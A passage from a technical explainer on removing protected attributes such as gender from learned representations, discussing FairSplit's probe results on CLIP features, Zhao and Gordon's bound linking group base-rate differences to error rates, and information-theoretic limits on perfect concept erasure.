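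| COMPAS | 25% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 35.2% |

FairSplit trained a small network on top of frozen CLIP representations. A linear probe predicted gender from the fair part with 50% to 64% accuracy, depending on the task, while a neural probe reached 89% to 97%. In the network from the CelebA row, even the linear probe reached 88.2% on the fair part, slightly more than its 85.7% on the whole representation of an ordinary network. Training that pushes gender into the sensitive coordinates evidently makes the network encode gender more strongly overall, and some of this ends up in the fair part too.

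Yet the gap in this network's decisions fell by almost two thirds, because its classifier learned to make little use of gender although gender was easy to read. That may be enough for someone who only deploys this classifier, but someone who passes the fair coordinates on to others can't assume that their classifiers, especially nonlinear ones, will also make little use of gender. When *FairSplit* replaced the linear classifier on CelebA with a neural network and trained again, the gap was 23.1 instead of 18.3.

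Neural probes do well even though the Gaussian kernel should in principle detect nonlinear dependence. This is possible because training only weighs the HSIC penalty against the other losses and never forces it to zero. Training also estimates HSIC from batches of 128 images, which probably reveals broad differences between groups better than fine ones.

### What complete removal costs

If a method gave the remainder the same distribution in every group, any classifier applied to it, linear or not, would accept the same share of each group. If the share of people who should be accepted according to the labels differs between groups, some of these decisions must be wrong.

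Zhao and Gordon turned this into a bound, which *FairSplit* uses to interpret its results. Let π_A and π_B be the shares of positive labels in the two groups, a_A and a_B the shares that the classifier accepts, and e_A and e_B its error rates. Within one group, the share accepted can differ from the share of positive labels by at most the error rate, because each error shifts the count by one person. Going from π_A to a_A, then to a_B, then to π_B gives

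|π_A − π_B| ≤ e_A + |a_A − a_B| + e_B.

If 80% of group A and 40% of group B are surgeons, a classifier that labels the same share of each group as surgeons must have error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 40 percentage points. It could be wrong about 20% of each group, or about 40% of one group and nobody in the other. A better erasure method can't lower this bound. If both groups had the same share of surgeons, the bound would be zero, and removing the protected attribute completely might not reduce accuracy.

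The bound also shows which reductions in the gap need not lower accuracy. In CelebA, the shares of men and women labelled attractive differ by 40 points, but the ordinary network's decisions differed by 52.8, so the gap could fall to 40 without any loss of accuracy. One competing method reduced it to 45.9 with slightly higher average precision. At FairSplit's gap of 18.3, the two error rates must add up to at least 21.7 points.

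To isolate this effect, *FairSplit* resampled photographs, changing only the difference between men's and women's rates of smiling. The loss is measured in points of average precision.

| Difference in smiling rates | Gap, ordinary | Gap, FairSplit | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 25 points | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 45 points | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

In the bound, an error is a prediction that disagrees with its label. If the labels are biased, as attractiveness ratings may well be, disagreeing with them is not always bad.

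A second limit concerns everything in the representation, not just one task. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if an erased version X′ reveals nothing about the attribute Z, it can keep at most H(X|Z) of information about the original representation X, where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z is known. Since X′ depends on Z only through X, its information about X equals its information about Z plus its information about X when Z is known. The first term is zero, and the second can't exceed H(X|Z).

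The paper assumes finitely many representations, each occurring in only one group, as in a vocabulary where every word has a fixed gender label. Then H(X|Z) = H(X) − H(Z), so with two equal groups the minimum loss is one bit. This seems tiny compared with the hundreds of dimensions that LEOPARD deletes.

Removing all information about the group can discard just one bit and still force a classifier to make errors. Suppose groups A and B each have five equally common representations. Pair each one from A with one from B, and replace both with the same new vector. The new vectors carry no information about the group, and they keep log₂ 5 = 2.3 of the original 3.3 bits. Suppose also that four of the five in A are surgeons but only two of the five in B. However we choose the pairs, at least two must join a surgeon to someone who isn't one, and any classifier that uses the new vectors is wrong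 about one member of each such pair. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least 40 percentage points, which is the minimum set by Zhao and Gordon's bound.

An orthogonal projection can't form such pairs freely, because it merges two points only if they differ by a vector in V. The map would have to be nonlinear and work without a group label for new examples. When the representations are not equally common, they no longer pair off one to one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* then matches the two groups' distributions with an approximate algorithm, since finding the best match is computationally intractable. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several datasets, including representations from GPT-4, but notes that not all data allow a map to reach the limit.

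A map can keep more than H(X|Z) bits only if it reveals at least one bit about the attribute for every extra bit it keeps. In the case with ten representations, a map that keeps 2.8 bits must reveal at least half a bit about the group.
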